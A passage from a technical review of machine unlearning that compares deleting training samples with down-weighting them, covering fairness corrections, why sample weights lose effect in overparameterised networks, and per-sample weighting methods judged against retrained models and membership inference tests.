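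This calculation assumes that the attacker adapts to the corrected model. Qiao and colleagues write the attack in terms of the original model's parameters, which suggests that the altered inputs stayed the same after unlearning. In that case, a lower loss shows only that the corrected model resists an attack designed for the original model. An attacker who recalculated the attack with the new parameters would succeed again. The comparison between the hard and soft versions may still be fair, because both faced the same test.

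### Softness is only one of the differences

The hard versions choose samples only by their effect on the target metric. The soft versions come from the quadratic programme, which also keeps the predicted loss on ordinary data from rising. A method with this constraint should be more accurate than one without it, whether or not its weights are soft.

The stopping rule makes this difference larger, because it too ignores accuracy. A better comparison would test the soft version against every point on the deletion curve, to see whether any deletion rate gives the same fairness with higher accuracy.

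The soft versions can also increase the weight of helpful samples, while the hard versions can only delete harmful ones. The soft versions cap the predicted correction so that it does not reverse the fairness gap. The hard versions stop when another deletion makes fairness worse, but they cannot aim for a gap of zero.

For methods that work in small steps, the hard and soft versions also differ in how many epochs they can use for unlearning under the same limit. The hard version of gradient ascent with fine-tuning spends only half its epochs on the forget set, while the soft version can act on harmful samples in all 30.

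The step sizes may also differ. Qiao and colleagues set a learning rate of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.0005 for gradient ascent. If the soft version uses the higher rate for both, a sample with ε = −0.3 would, despite its smaller weight, push the model six times as hard in each step as a fully deleted sample does in ordinary gradient ascent.

CF-k and EU-k change even more between versions. The soft version of CF-k pushes the model away from harmful samples, which the hard version never does. The hard version of EU-k has at most 30 epochs to retrain its reset layer, while the soft version probably starts from the trained layer, since the weight changes alone could hardly train a reset layer to do the task. Starting from a trained layer might explain why EU-k has some of the largest fairness gains for the network, ranging from 74.9% on Jigsaw to 97.8% on Bank.

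### The missing control

To isolate softness, the experiment would need a version of deletion that follows the same constraints as the soft weights. In the notation of the quadratic programme, the control would choose the set S of samples to delete by solving:

minimise the sum of mⱼ over S
subject to
the sum of mⱼ over S ≥ −Δ
the sum of uⱼ over S ≤ 0

This is the same problem except for the squared penalty and the restriction of every weight change to 0 or −1. A further version could limit weights to between 0 and 1, to separate the effect of partial weights from the effect of increasing the weight of helpful samples.

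The earlier worked example with four samples and a gap of 2 shows why these extra versions matter.

| Version | Constraints | Partial weights | Strengthening | Predicted gap | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion (sample 1) | No | No | No | −1 | +2 |
| Constrained deletion (samples 2 and 3) | Yes | No | No | 1 | −2 |
| Weights from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
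| Quadratic programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic programme's soft weights improve both fairness and accuracy compared with ordinary deletion, but constrained deletion lowers the loss further. The soft weights' advantage in this example is that they close the gap completely, while constrained deletion leaves half of it. Strengthening samples adds nothing to either result.

The advantage of partial weights should shrink as the dataset grows. With four samples, each deletion changes the gap so much that deletion cannot bring it to zero without breaking a constraint, but with thousands of samples, many combinations of deletions bring it very close to zero.

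Li and Liu's linear programme makes the control easy to build because it leaves at most two samples with partial weights. Rounding each of these weights to 0 or 1 changes it by at most 0.5. If each sample has an influence of 0.0002 on the gap, rounding both weights changes the predicted gap by at most 0.0002, which is negligible compared with a gap of 0.15.

These are only predictions, and they might be more accurate for soft weights than for deletion. Testing this would require measuring the actual gap and accuracy after unlearning in the control.

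Another useful control would be to take a gradient step directly on the validation metrics, without the sample weights, using the same constraints and a similar step length. If this worked just as well, the sample weights would help explain the correction but would not be necessary for it.

### Evidence from related methods

Two earlier experiments approximate parts of the missing control, although both retrain the model instead of unlearning. Nearly all the weights in Li and Liu's linear programme are binary, so its fairness gains can't come mainly from partial weights. They also considered letting some samples gain weight, but saw no conspicuous benefit in practice and left it out for simplicity and efficiency. This suggests that choosing samples with accuracy in mind matters more than increasing the weight of helpful ones.

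The other experiment is the comparison in *IFFair* between one shared partial weight and the nearly binary weights of a linear programme. Here are the accuracies for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Original | One shared weight | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70.24% | 71.68% | 70.46% |
| German | 66.00% | 66.50% | 66.00% |
| LSAC | 71.00% | 71.13% | 77.82% |
| Adult | 82.58% | 82.54% | 83.09% |
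| Compas | 65.21% | 63.42% | 64.40% |
| Communities | 82.21% | 80.20% | 81.20% |
| MEPS | 78.87% | 78.87% | 81.17% |

The linear programme gave higher accuracy than the shared weight on five of the seven datasets. *IFFair* summarises the average improvement in fairness as about 50% for both versions. But the linear programme's average improvements on each of the four fairness metrics range from 53.8% to 81.8%, so its overall average must be higher than 50%.

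The shared partial weight did worse than an almost binary scheme, though it should have done better if softness were the main source of improvement. This suggests that the choice of samples matters more, but the evidence is weak because the two versions also differ in other ways.

*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) compared weighted and uniform removal for privacy requests. The weighted method removes harmful samples at full strength and samples that help accuracy at reduced strength. In the paper's tests, it gave better predictions than both standard unlearning and retraining without the deleted samples.

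This comparison has the same confound as the one by Qiao and colleagues, because only the weighted method takes accuracy into account. Higher accuracy than the retrained model is also a mixed result when the goal is complete forgetting, because the weighted method may have kept some of the useful information it was supposed to remove.

### What the experiments did not measure

Qiao and colleagues deliberately did not measure forgetting, so the 104 comparisons do not show how much of the flagged data the soft versions remove. A developer could test this by running membership inference on the most harmful samples before and after each kind of correction, and comparing the results with those from a model retrained without those samples.

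The experiments also changed only the last layer of each network. For a ResNet-18 with two classes, that is 1,026 of about 11 million parameters. The other layers stay the same, so they keep whatever they learned from the harmful samples. If those layers mix gender and hair colour in one feature, changing the last layer can make the model rely less on that feature but cannot separate the two. The results for large classifiers therefore show that soft weights can adjust a simple model on top of a fixed network, but not whether they can reweight a sample's effect on the whole network.

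Qiao and colleagues did not test language models either, citing limited resources and a lack of established benchmarks. *RapidUn* (2025) has since used influence scores to weight both forget and retain samples when language models unlearn poisoned answers.

No one seems to have independently replicated the main comparison, which Qiao and colleagues published in its final form in March 2026. Deletion and reweighting both gave much less encouraging results in a related experiment on language models, described in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the training examples by how much each should encourage or discourage this behaviour, and selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking.

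They then retrained four models, with one to seven billion parameters, after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. To see whether the influence scores had picked the right examples, they made the same changes to random sets of the same size. They also kept the order of the training data fixed so reshuffling could not cause differences between runs.

Neither deleting the selected examples nor giving them extra weight reliably changed how often models declined. Some changes had the opposite effect from the one predicted, and the selected examples offered no consistent advantage over random ones. When Luo and colleagues varied the weight, the behaviour did not change steadily with it. The same examples could change the behaviour when their answers were rewritten. Models declined more often after training on answers that declined, and less often after training on answers that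 did not.

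## Does a small weight act like a partial deletion in a large network?

A small weight may not act like a partial deletion in a large network. In a simple model, halving a sample's weight removes very roughly half of its influence, but in a large network that trains for long enough, it may remove none. Such networks are often overparameterised, which means they have enough parameters to fit every training sample. Weights determine which samples a model fits when it can't fit them all, but a model that can fit them all will eventually do so, even if one sample counts for only 1% as much as another. If a developer deletes that sample, training no longer pushes the model to fit it.

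### A boundary that does not depend on the weights

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the sample's margin, the score the model gives in favour of the right answer. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If the data are separable, meaning that some boundary puts every training sample on the correct side, scaling up all the parameters always lowers the loss. Training then never reaches a minimum, and the parameters grow without limit while the boundary settles.

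Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the boundary of a linear model trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, tends to the maximum-margin boundary. This boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest samples. For a sample with a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m), so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the samples with the smallest margins, and only they still move the boundary.

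Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that the limit is the same for any positive weights within fixed bounds. The reason is that a weight c multiplies the loss, and

c e^(−m) = e^(−(m + ln(1/c)))

Giving a sample a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to its margin. That change is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. Deleting the sample is equivalent to adding an infinite amount, so its effect never becomes negligible, however large the margins grow.

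The weights do affect the speed of training. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most, up to constant factors:

(ln n + D + M) / (γ ln t)

In this bound, n is the number of samples, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and γ is the largest achievable margin. D measures the mismatch between the weights and each sample's role in supporting the final boundary. Training is faster when the samples near the boundary have large weights. But the weights appear only in the numerator, so their effect fades as the number of steps t grows. It fades slowly, because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

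### Three points on a line

Suppose a classifier is trained on two positive samples, at 1 and 3, and a negative one at −3. The maximum-margin boundary is at −1, halfway between the closest opposing samples, −3 and 1. Without the sample at 1, the boundary is at 0, halfway between −3 and 3.

The model gives each point x the score ax + b. Let c be the weight of the sample at 1. With the simpler exponential loss e^(−m), the total loss is

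c e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−(3a+b)) + e^(−(3a−b))

For a given slope a, the loss is lowest at b = ½ ln(1 + c e^(2a)), and the boundary is at −b/a. The table shows how the boundary moves as the slope grows during training.

| Slope a | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.01 | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.06 | −0.77 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.77 | 0 |
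| 50 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.95 | 0 |

At slope 1, a weight of 0.01 has almost the same effect as deletion, but at slope 50 it has almost the same effect as full weight. As the slope grows, the boundary approaches −1 for every positive weight, including 0.01 (ε = −0.99), and approaches 0 only when the weight is exactly 0 (ε = −1). The influence function can't describe this jump because it relies on training reaching a minimum that shifts smoothly with the weights.

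(Gradient descent changes a and b together, so it follows a somewhat different path. It also keeps a² + b² small, whereas the usual maximum-margin problem involves only a². Both problems give −1 and 0 here.)

This linear model would approach the limit very slowly. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that its slope grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a slope of 10 would take on the order of 500 million steps. In experiments with neural networks, the effect of the weights has disappeared much sooner.

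### The same result with squared loss

Weights can also lose their effect when the loss does have a minimum. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and its output is the first parameter times the first input entry plus the second parameter times the second entry. One training sample has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the other has input (1, 1) and target 0. Only the parameters (1, −1) fit both samples, so training with squared loss ends there whatever positive weights the samples have. If the developer deletes the second sample, training changes only the first parameter and ends at (1, 0).

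In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that reweighted training reaches the same solution as ordinary unweighted training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) for linear models with more parameters than samples, and approximately for very wide neural networks. The result also covers weights that change during training, provided each settles at a positive value. In a small test with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, they compared ordinary training, fixed weights, and a method that keeps raising the weight of the group with the higher loss. All three reached the same parameters.

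These proofs assume very long training, and very wide networks behave more simply than ordinary ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks show the same pattern.

### What happened in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes at 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, whereas importance weighting usually means choosing weights that make the training data resemble some other population. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and ran each ratio nine times with different random starts.

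Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, most ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The differently weighted networks agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine runs before comparing the ratios, which removes some of the randomness and favors the first figure. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start.

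Removing training images from one class made the networks assign more test images to the other. This effect lasted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct it.

The effect of the weights can last longer than a normal training run. Under the more extreme weights, BERT, a language model from 2018, needed more than 100 epochs of fine-tuning before its predictions settled. Developers typically stop after three or four epochs.

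*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and again found that the effect faded. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined how weights help early in training. A small network was trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With larger weights for the rare digits, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same place with or without weights, and the weights change only the order in which the classes are learned.

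### Dropping data or reweighting it

Research on group robustness, which aims to raise a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, directly compares deletion with reweighting. In CelebA, for example, few blond people are men, so a model that predicts hair colour partly from gender does badly on blond men. A developer can either give rare groups more weight or use subsampling, which deletes random samples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Subsampling is a form of binary removal, but it doesn't single out harmful samples.

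Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared reweighting with deletion on networks of different sizes. With reweighting, the smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, and networks large enough to fit all the training data got more than 60% wrong. But a large network trained on a balanced subset containing only 3.4% of the data got 15.1% of its worst group wrong. Its average error was 11.1%, slightly lower than the small network's 11.3%.

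Large networks may tend to learn solutions that require them to memorise few samples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images follow a shortcut such as gender, while the real feature is noisy and gives the wrong label for 20% of the images in every group. A network that uses the shortcut must memorise the 100 exceptions, and one that uses the real feature must memorise 200 images, so the network would learn the shortcut. If we delete 800 of the 900 images that follow the shortcut, the shortcut still has 100 exceptions, but the real feature has only 40. Giving those 800 images a small weight instead would leave the counts at 100 and 200, so the network would still learn the shortcut.

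*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme samples, and a larger class usually has more extreme ones. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.5 for the largest of 100. A boundary halfway between the extremes of two such classes would lie about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Deleting samples from the larger class removes this bias, but giving them smaller positive weights leaves the extreme samples in place. If the data have hard limits, as in a uniform distribution, both classes extend about equally far, so deletion brings no such benefit.

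They also retrained the last layer of a network on balanced subsets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, both accuracies improved. The baseline was ordinary training, so these figures don't show that deletion works better than reweighting.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that careful tuning almost closes the gap between deleting and reweighting data. They used four standard datasets and selected each model by its accuracy on the worst group in a validation set. The second column gives the results without early stopping or strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large parameters).

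| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, fully tuned | Without early stopping or strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Reweighting lost most of its advantage over ordinary training, while subsampling kept nearly all of its accuracy. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch instead of 33. Deletion may also partly explain the success of tuned reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best reweighted model on CelebA stopped training so early that it had seen only 44% of the images from the larger groups.

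Deletion helps only if it balances the right groups, though. When the classes were balanced without regard to gender or background, subsampling scored 69.6%, worse than ordinary training, while reweighting scored 76.2%. Random deletion from a large class can remove most of a rare group inside it, whereas reweighting keeps every sample.

### What restores the effect of weights

Early stopping helps because it ends training before the margins grow large. However, Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real applications in which weighted methods did not clearly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

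Strong regularisation stops the parameters from growing, so training reaches a minimum that depends on the example weights. In the three-point table, this is like holding the slope at 1 or 2. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. In a deeper network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but the effect disappeared without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

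The penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below L, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times √L. A sample's weight alone therefore no longer determines its influence. In the example, a weight of 0.01 removes nearly all of the sample's effect at slope 1 but only about half at slope 5. Byrd and Lipton object that a developer has no principled way to choose the penalty that gives a weight its intended effect.

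Another remedy is a loss that falls more slowly. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the maximum-margin result fails for losses with heavy enough tails. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall like a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. With the 1/m loss, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as multiplying the margin by 100, and this effect persists as the margins grow. Once all margins are large enough, the best boundary in the example depends on the weight but not on the slope. It is at −1.12 for weight 1, −0.84 for weight 0.5 and −0.06 for weight 0.01.

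Weights can also keep their effect when only the last layer changes, as in the unlearning comparisons by Qiao and colleagues. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in this setting, where the layer has too few parameters to fit every training example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence-based weights raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over retraining the last layer on a small balanced dataset. This suggests that soft weights have a small advantage over dropping data when the weights have an effect. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that models with a retrained last layer can still rely on misleading features.

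A small last layer does not guarantee that sample weights will affect the final boundary either. If a network already classifies all its training samples correctly, its last layer separates them, however small that layer is. Retraining the layer on the same samples for long enough, without regularisation, would again lead to the maximum-margin boundary. Using held-out data makes this less likely because the network has not already fitted it.

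### Weighted updates and weighted retraining

For unlearning, the method therefore matters as much as the weight. If a developer gives the cat photograph labelled "chair" a weight of 0.1 and retrains a large network until it fits every training sample, the network will still memorise the photograph with that label. A membership inference test might still detect the photograph.

A short weighted update of the trained model avoids this problem. Its steps scale with the weight change, so there is no jump between ε = −0.99 and ε = −1. The update has to stop before the network fits the sample again. The correction may disappear if the developer then fine-tunes the network for long enough on all the data with positive weights.

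Short updates face a different problem when the model already fits its data perfectly. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) points out that the loss gradients then vanish, so methods that rely on them get no usable information. The original model may also already minimize the loss on the retain set, so finding a minimum there does not identify an unlearned model. In the two-parameter example, (1, −1) fits the retained sample perfectly and both samples have a gradient of zero, so no choice of weights produces an update.

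Block and colleagues instead look for the simplest model that fits the retain set. Their method allows only changes that, to a first approximation, keep the model's outputs on retained samples the same. In the example, these are changes to the second parameter, and the smallest parameters they can reach are (1, 0), the same result as retraining without the deleted sample. This solves the problem for deletion, but it doesn't define what effect a half-weighted sample should still have on the model.

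Large models are not always harder to unlearn from. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that overparameterisation had benefits in tests of unlearning performance, and that the effect of model size depends on whether the goal is privacy or removing bias.

A developer can check whether the weights had any effect by comparing the loss on the down-weighted samples in the weighted model and in a model trained without those samples. If the loss is near zero in the weighted model and high in the other, the weighted model has memorised the samples despite their small weights. For a group of similar samples, deleting a random half is more likely than halving all their weights to have an effect that lasts through long training.

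## Can weights help when every flagged sample must be forgotten completely?

When every flagged sample must be forgotten completely, all of them have a target weight of 0, but an unlearning method can still use update weights to make some samples affect the updates more than others. Ideally, these weights would stop the updates for each sample once the model performs on it as it would after retraining without the flagged samples.

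### Too little and too much forgetting at once

A model's confidence on a sample is the probability it gives to the sample's label. Yu and colleagues call a sample under-forgotten if the unlearned model's confidence is higher than the retrained model's by more than a small margin, and over-forgotten if it is lower by more than that margin.

Suppose a forget set contains an ordinary photograph of a chair and a photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair". The figures in the table are invented.

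| Photograph | Original model | Retrained model | Equal pressure on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.985 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The retrained model still recognises the chair because it learned from other chairs, but nothing in its training data would lead it to label the cat a chair. Giving both photographs equal weight during unlearning makes the model forget the chair photograph too much and the cat photograph too little, even though its average confidence on the two exactly matches the retrained model's.

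*PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in real image classifiers by comparing original and retrained models on random forget sets of 3,000 images. Retraining changed little for the images on which the original model was most confident. Most of the lost confidence and new errors came from images near the boundary between classes, where the original model was less sure.

Many unlearning methods don't account for this difference. Random labelling, for example, trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels, which pushes its confidence on every flagged sample towards zero. Training on the retain set counteracts this, but the resulting confidence may not match the retrained model's.

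The problem gets worse when a request covers some classes much more than others. A customer who closes a shopping account may have made hundreds of purchases in one category and only a handful in others. As the uneven forget sets from CIFAR-100 showed, a retrained model hardly recognises a class that has lost nearly all its images, but it should still do well on a class that has lost only a few.

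Yu and colleagues used the same forget sets to test SalUn, a version of random labelling that changes only the parameters most relevant to the forget set. With the even set, SalUn's accuracy on the removed images was 2.18 points below the retrained model's, so it forgot slightly too much. With the most uneven set, it was 2.97 points above, so overall it forgot too little.

### A weight that follows each sample's confidence

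FaLW, the method of Yu and colleagues, judges each flagged sample against unseen images of the same class, because the retrained model's confidence is unknown without retraining. If the model's confidence is p on the flagged sample and has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the unseen images, the sample's z-score and weight are:

z = (p − μ) / σ

w = 1 + sign(z) × tanh(|z|)^(1/B)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the weight stays between 0 and 2. The balance factor B depends on how common the class is in the forget set:

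B = (average number of flagged samples per class / number in this class)^τ

Yu and colleagues set τ between 0.1 and 0.2. B is 1 for a class of average size and larger for a rare class, so the weight of a rare class reacts more strongly to small deviations. The table assumes an average of 150 flagged images per class and τ = 0.2.

| z | 500 flagged images | 150 flagged images | 5 flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
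| −1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| +1 | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.87 |

At z = 0, the sample looks like an unseen one, but its weight is still 1. The weight falls only after the confidence drops below the class mean, so the final result also depends on how strongly training on the retain set counteracts the forgetting.

Yu and colleagues score each method by averaging its gaps to the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, and a membership inference score.

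| Test | SalUn | FaLW |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% removed, uneven | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% removed, mildly uneven | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% removed, even | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% removed, most uneven | 2.29 | 1.30 |

(A caption in the paper swaps the settings of the first two tests. The column headings agree with the appendix.)

Yu and colleagues also added the weights to four existing methods, which isolates their effect better than the fairness comparisons did. On CIFAR-100, the average gap fell from 5.70 to 1.17 for random labelling and from 2.44 to 0.33 for SalUn. SFRon already had adaptive weights, and replacing them with FaLW's cut the gap from 2.95 to 0.62. Gradient ascent improved only from 19.07 to 16.47. Without the weights it had barely forgotten anything, and a weight of at most 2 can at most double a sample's loss.

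FaLW's advantage over other adaptive weights is sometimes small. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet with an even forget set, FaLW had a gap of 0.79 and SFRon had a gap of 0.83.

The average gap also hides large errors in rare classes. In the most uneven CIFAR-100 test, FaLW's accuracy on the whole forget set was only 1.14 points above the retrained model's, but its accuracy on the classes with the fewest flagged images was 13.04 points below. Without the balance factor, the shortfall was 18.76 points. The factor therefore removed less than a third of the error, and the overall gap hardly changed because these classes contain so few of the flagged images. (Yu and colleagues at one point describe the rare classes as under-forgotten, but accuracy below the retrained model's means over-forgetting.)

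This might be partly because FaLW computes μ with the current model, so the reference moves during unlearning. If unlearning damages a whole class, confidence on the unseen images falls too. A flagged sample can then have a z-score near zero even though the retrained model would be much more confident about it. Yu and colleagues name a different limitation, FaLW's need for held-out data.

### Weights on the remaining classes

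When a model must forget a whole class, it should no longer classify that class correctly, and its mistakes should resemble those of a model trained without the class. A model trained without cars usually classifies a car as a truck. If an unlearned model instead spreads its answers evenly over birds, ships and frogs, an attacker can tell that it was not simply trained without cars.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, correct this with tilted reweighting. Their weights apply to the model's possible answers, so they are neither target weights nor update weights. For each image of the forgotten class, the method sets the probability of that class to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. It then multiplies each remaining probability by exp(βs), where s is the similarity between that class and the forgotten one, and rescales again. Fine-tuning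 then trains the model to output these probabilities.

In an invented example, the original model gives a photograph of a car these probabilities, and β is 10, as in the paper's comparisons:

| Class | Original | Rescaled | Similarity to cars | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Ship | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |

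To test the method, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured how often the model treated images from a forgotten class as members of the most similar remaining class. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 95.27% for retrained models, 95.82% for tilted reweighting and 9.62% for SalUn. Both unlearning methods had zero accuracy on the forgotten class, so forget accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. Complete forgetting should produce this shift here, although Haruna and colleagues treated a similar one, from young women to old women, as a sign of bias.

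A stronger attack, U-LiRA, still distinguished models unlearned with tilted reweighting from retrained ones 71.12% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. It succeeded 72.57% of the time against plain fine-tuning and 71.91% against SCRUB. In the thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that tilted reweighting narrows the gap to retrained models on this attack by 19%. That figure matches the reduction from SCRUB's result to the 67.72% for a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers. The full method narrows the gap by about 4%.

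The similarities are the same for every image in the class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tried a separate set for each image, but the results matched retraining less well.

### Samples that may not need unlearning

A method can also save work by giving some flagged samples an update weight of 0 from the start. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked whether samples that hardly affected the model need unlearning. They ranked samples by their estimated influence on either test predictions or the model's prediction for the sample itself.

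They first retrained models without the lowest-ranked samples and checked whether the models still classified those samples correctly. With the best ranking method, they could remove about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with almost no loss of accuracy on the removed images. The least influential images were mostly planes, cars, ships and trucks, which are probably easy to learn from other examples.

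They then removed low-influence samples before running top-ranked algorithms from a 2023 unlearning competition. Shrinking both the forget set and the retain set cut the running time by up to about 50%, with little change in accuracy on the full sets. They could leave out fewer samples on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images and each image matters more. The reported time seems to cover only the unlearning run, so a company would also need time to compute the influence scores, though it could reuse them for later requests.

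To check privacy, Kleiman and colleagues trained a simple attack to tell the forget set from unseen test images. Against the competition's winning algorithm, the attack was 50.9% accurate with the full forget set and 50.7% accurate after they left out any flagged images among the 60% of training data with the least influence. Against the runner-up, the figures were 52.2% and 51.9%. The margin of error was about one percentage point.

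This supports skipping low-influence samples only on average. The skipped samples receive no direct update and still have some influence, so the method could not meet a standard such as certified removal without further proof. Duplicates are another risk. If someone uploaded the same photograph twice, removing either copy alone changes almost nothing, so both can have low scores. Skipping both would leave the model with what it learned from them. The retraining test would reveal this for the groups it removed, but it showed almost no loss only up to about 10% of the data, far short of 60%.

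Yoo and colleagues' PeriUn also skips part of the forget set, unlearning only the flagged samples on which the original model is least confident, because retraining affects those most. They score the result by multiplying three terms, each 1 minus the accuracy gap to the retrained model on the forget, retain or test set. A perfect match scores 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn with this selection scored 22 points higher than the best competing method.

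*IMU* (2025) instead scales each sample's update in proportion to its influence score, so a sample with little influence gets a small update rather than none.

### Why matching the average is not enough

An attacker's average accuracy can be close to chance while some forgotten records remain exposed. Suppose an attacker can identify 20 of 1,000 forgotten records with certainty and must guess about the other 980. On a test with those 1,000 records and 1,000 unseen ones, the attacker's expected accuracy is only 50.5%, well within the margin of error in Kleiman and colleagues' privacy check. A low score may also mean that the attack is weak, a problem that *SMI* (2026) calls "illusory forgetting".

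FaLW weights each sample individually, but it does so by comparing the model's confidence on that sample with the average for unseen samples of the class. Suppose confidence on unseen chairs has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If confidence on the chair and the mislabelled cat is 0.5, FaLW gives both a weight of 0.68 when B is 1, although confidence on the chair needs to rise and confidence on the cat needs to fall much further. When confidence on the cat reaches 0.3, its weight is only 0.24, even though the retrained model's confidence is 0.05. The weights can correct differences between classes, but they shrink too early for the records the model has memorised most.

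Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, show that average accuracy can hide large differences in how well methods forget individual images. They unlearned 600 CIFAR-10 images that the model had highly memorised and 600 that it had barely memorised. Forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 points after SCRUB and by 7.75 points after gradient ascent with fine-tuning. They then attacked the memorised images one by one to detect whether each had been in the training data, with a false positive rate of 1%. The attack detected 8.53% of the forgotten images after SCRUB and 22.75% after gradient ascent with fine-tuning.

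When the forget set contained only memorised images, the second figure was 6%. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradients of a mixed batch makes the update too weak for the memorised images. That would be a reason to give those images larger update weights, but not every method showed this pattern. With NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, detection was slightly lower for the mixed set.

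Unlearning can also reduce accuracy on retained records. The retrained model correctly classified 96.19% of the memorised images in the retain set, but the models produced by the four unlearning methods correctly classified only 45% to 81%. Their accuracy on the whole retain set was still at least 94%.

Choosing how strongly to unlearn each record is difficult. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that samples are forgotten at different speeds, so a stopping point that protects some can leave others more exposed. A simple method of stopping separately for each sample did not improve privacy. With two leading algorithms, more than half of the training samples outside the forget set also became easier to detect.

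A better test compares each record with its own reference. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides the unlearned model's confidence on a record by the average confidence of four models trained without the forget set, then takes the logarithm. The example with equal pressure gives ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.3 for the cat and ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.6 for the chair, so the test reveals both errors. But a company that has already trained four models without the forget set could release one of them, so this test is more useful for research and occasional audits than for routine requests.

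## How does the choice play out in language models?

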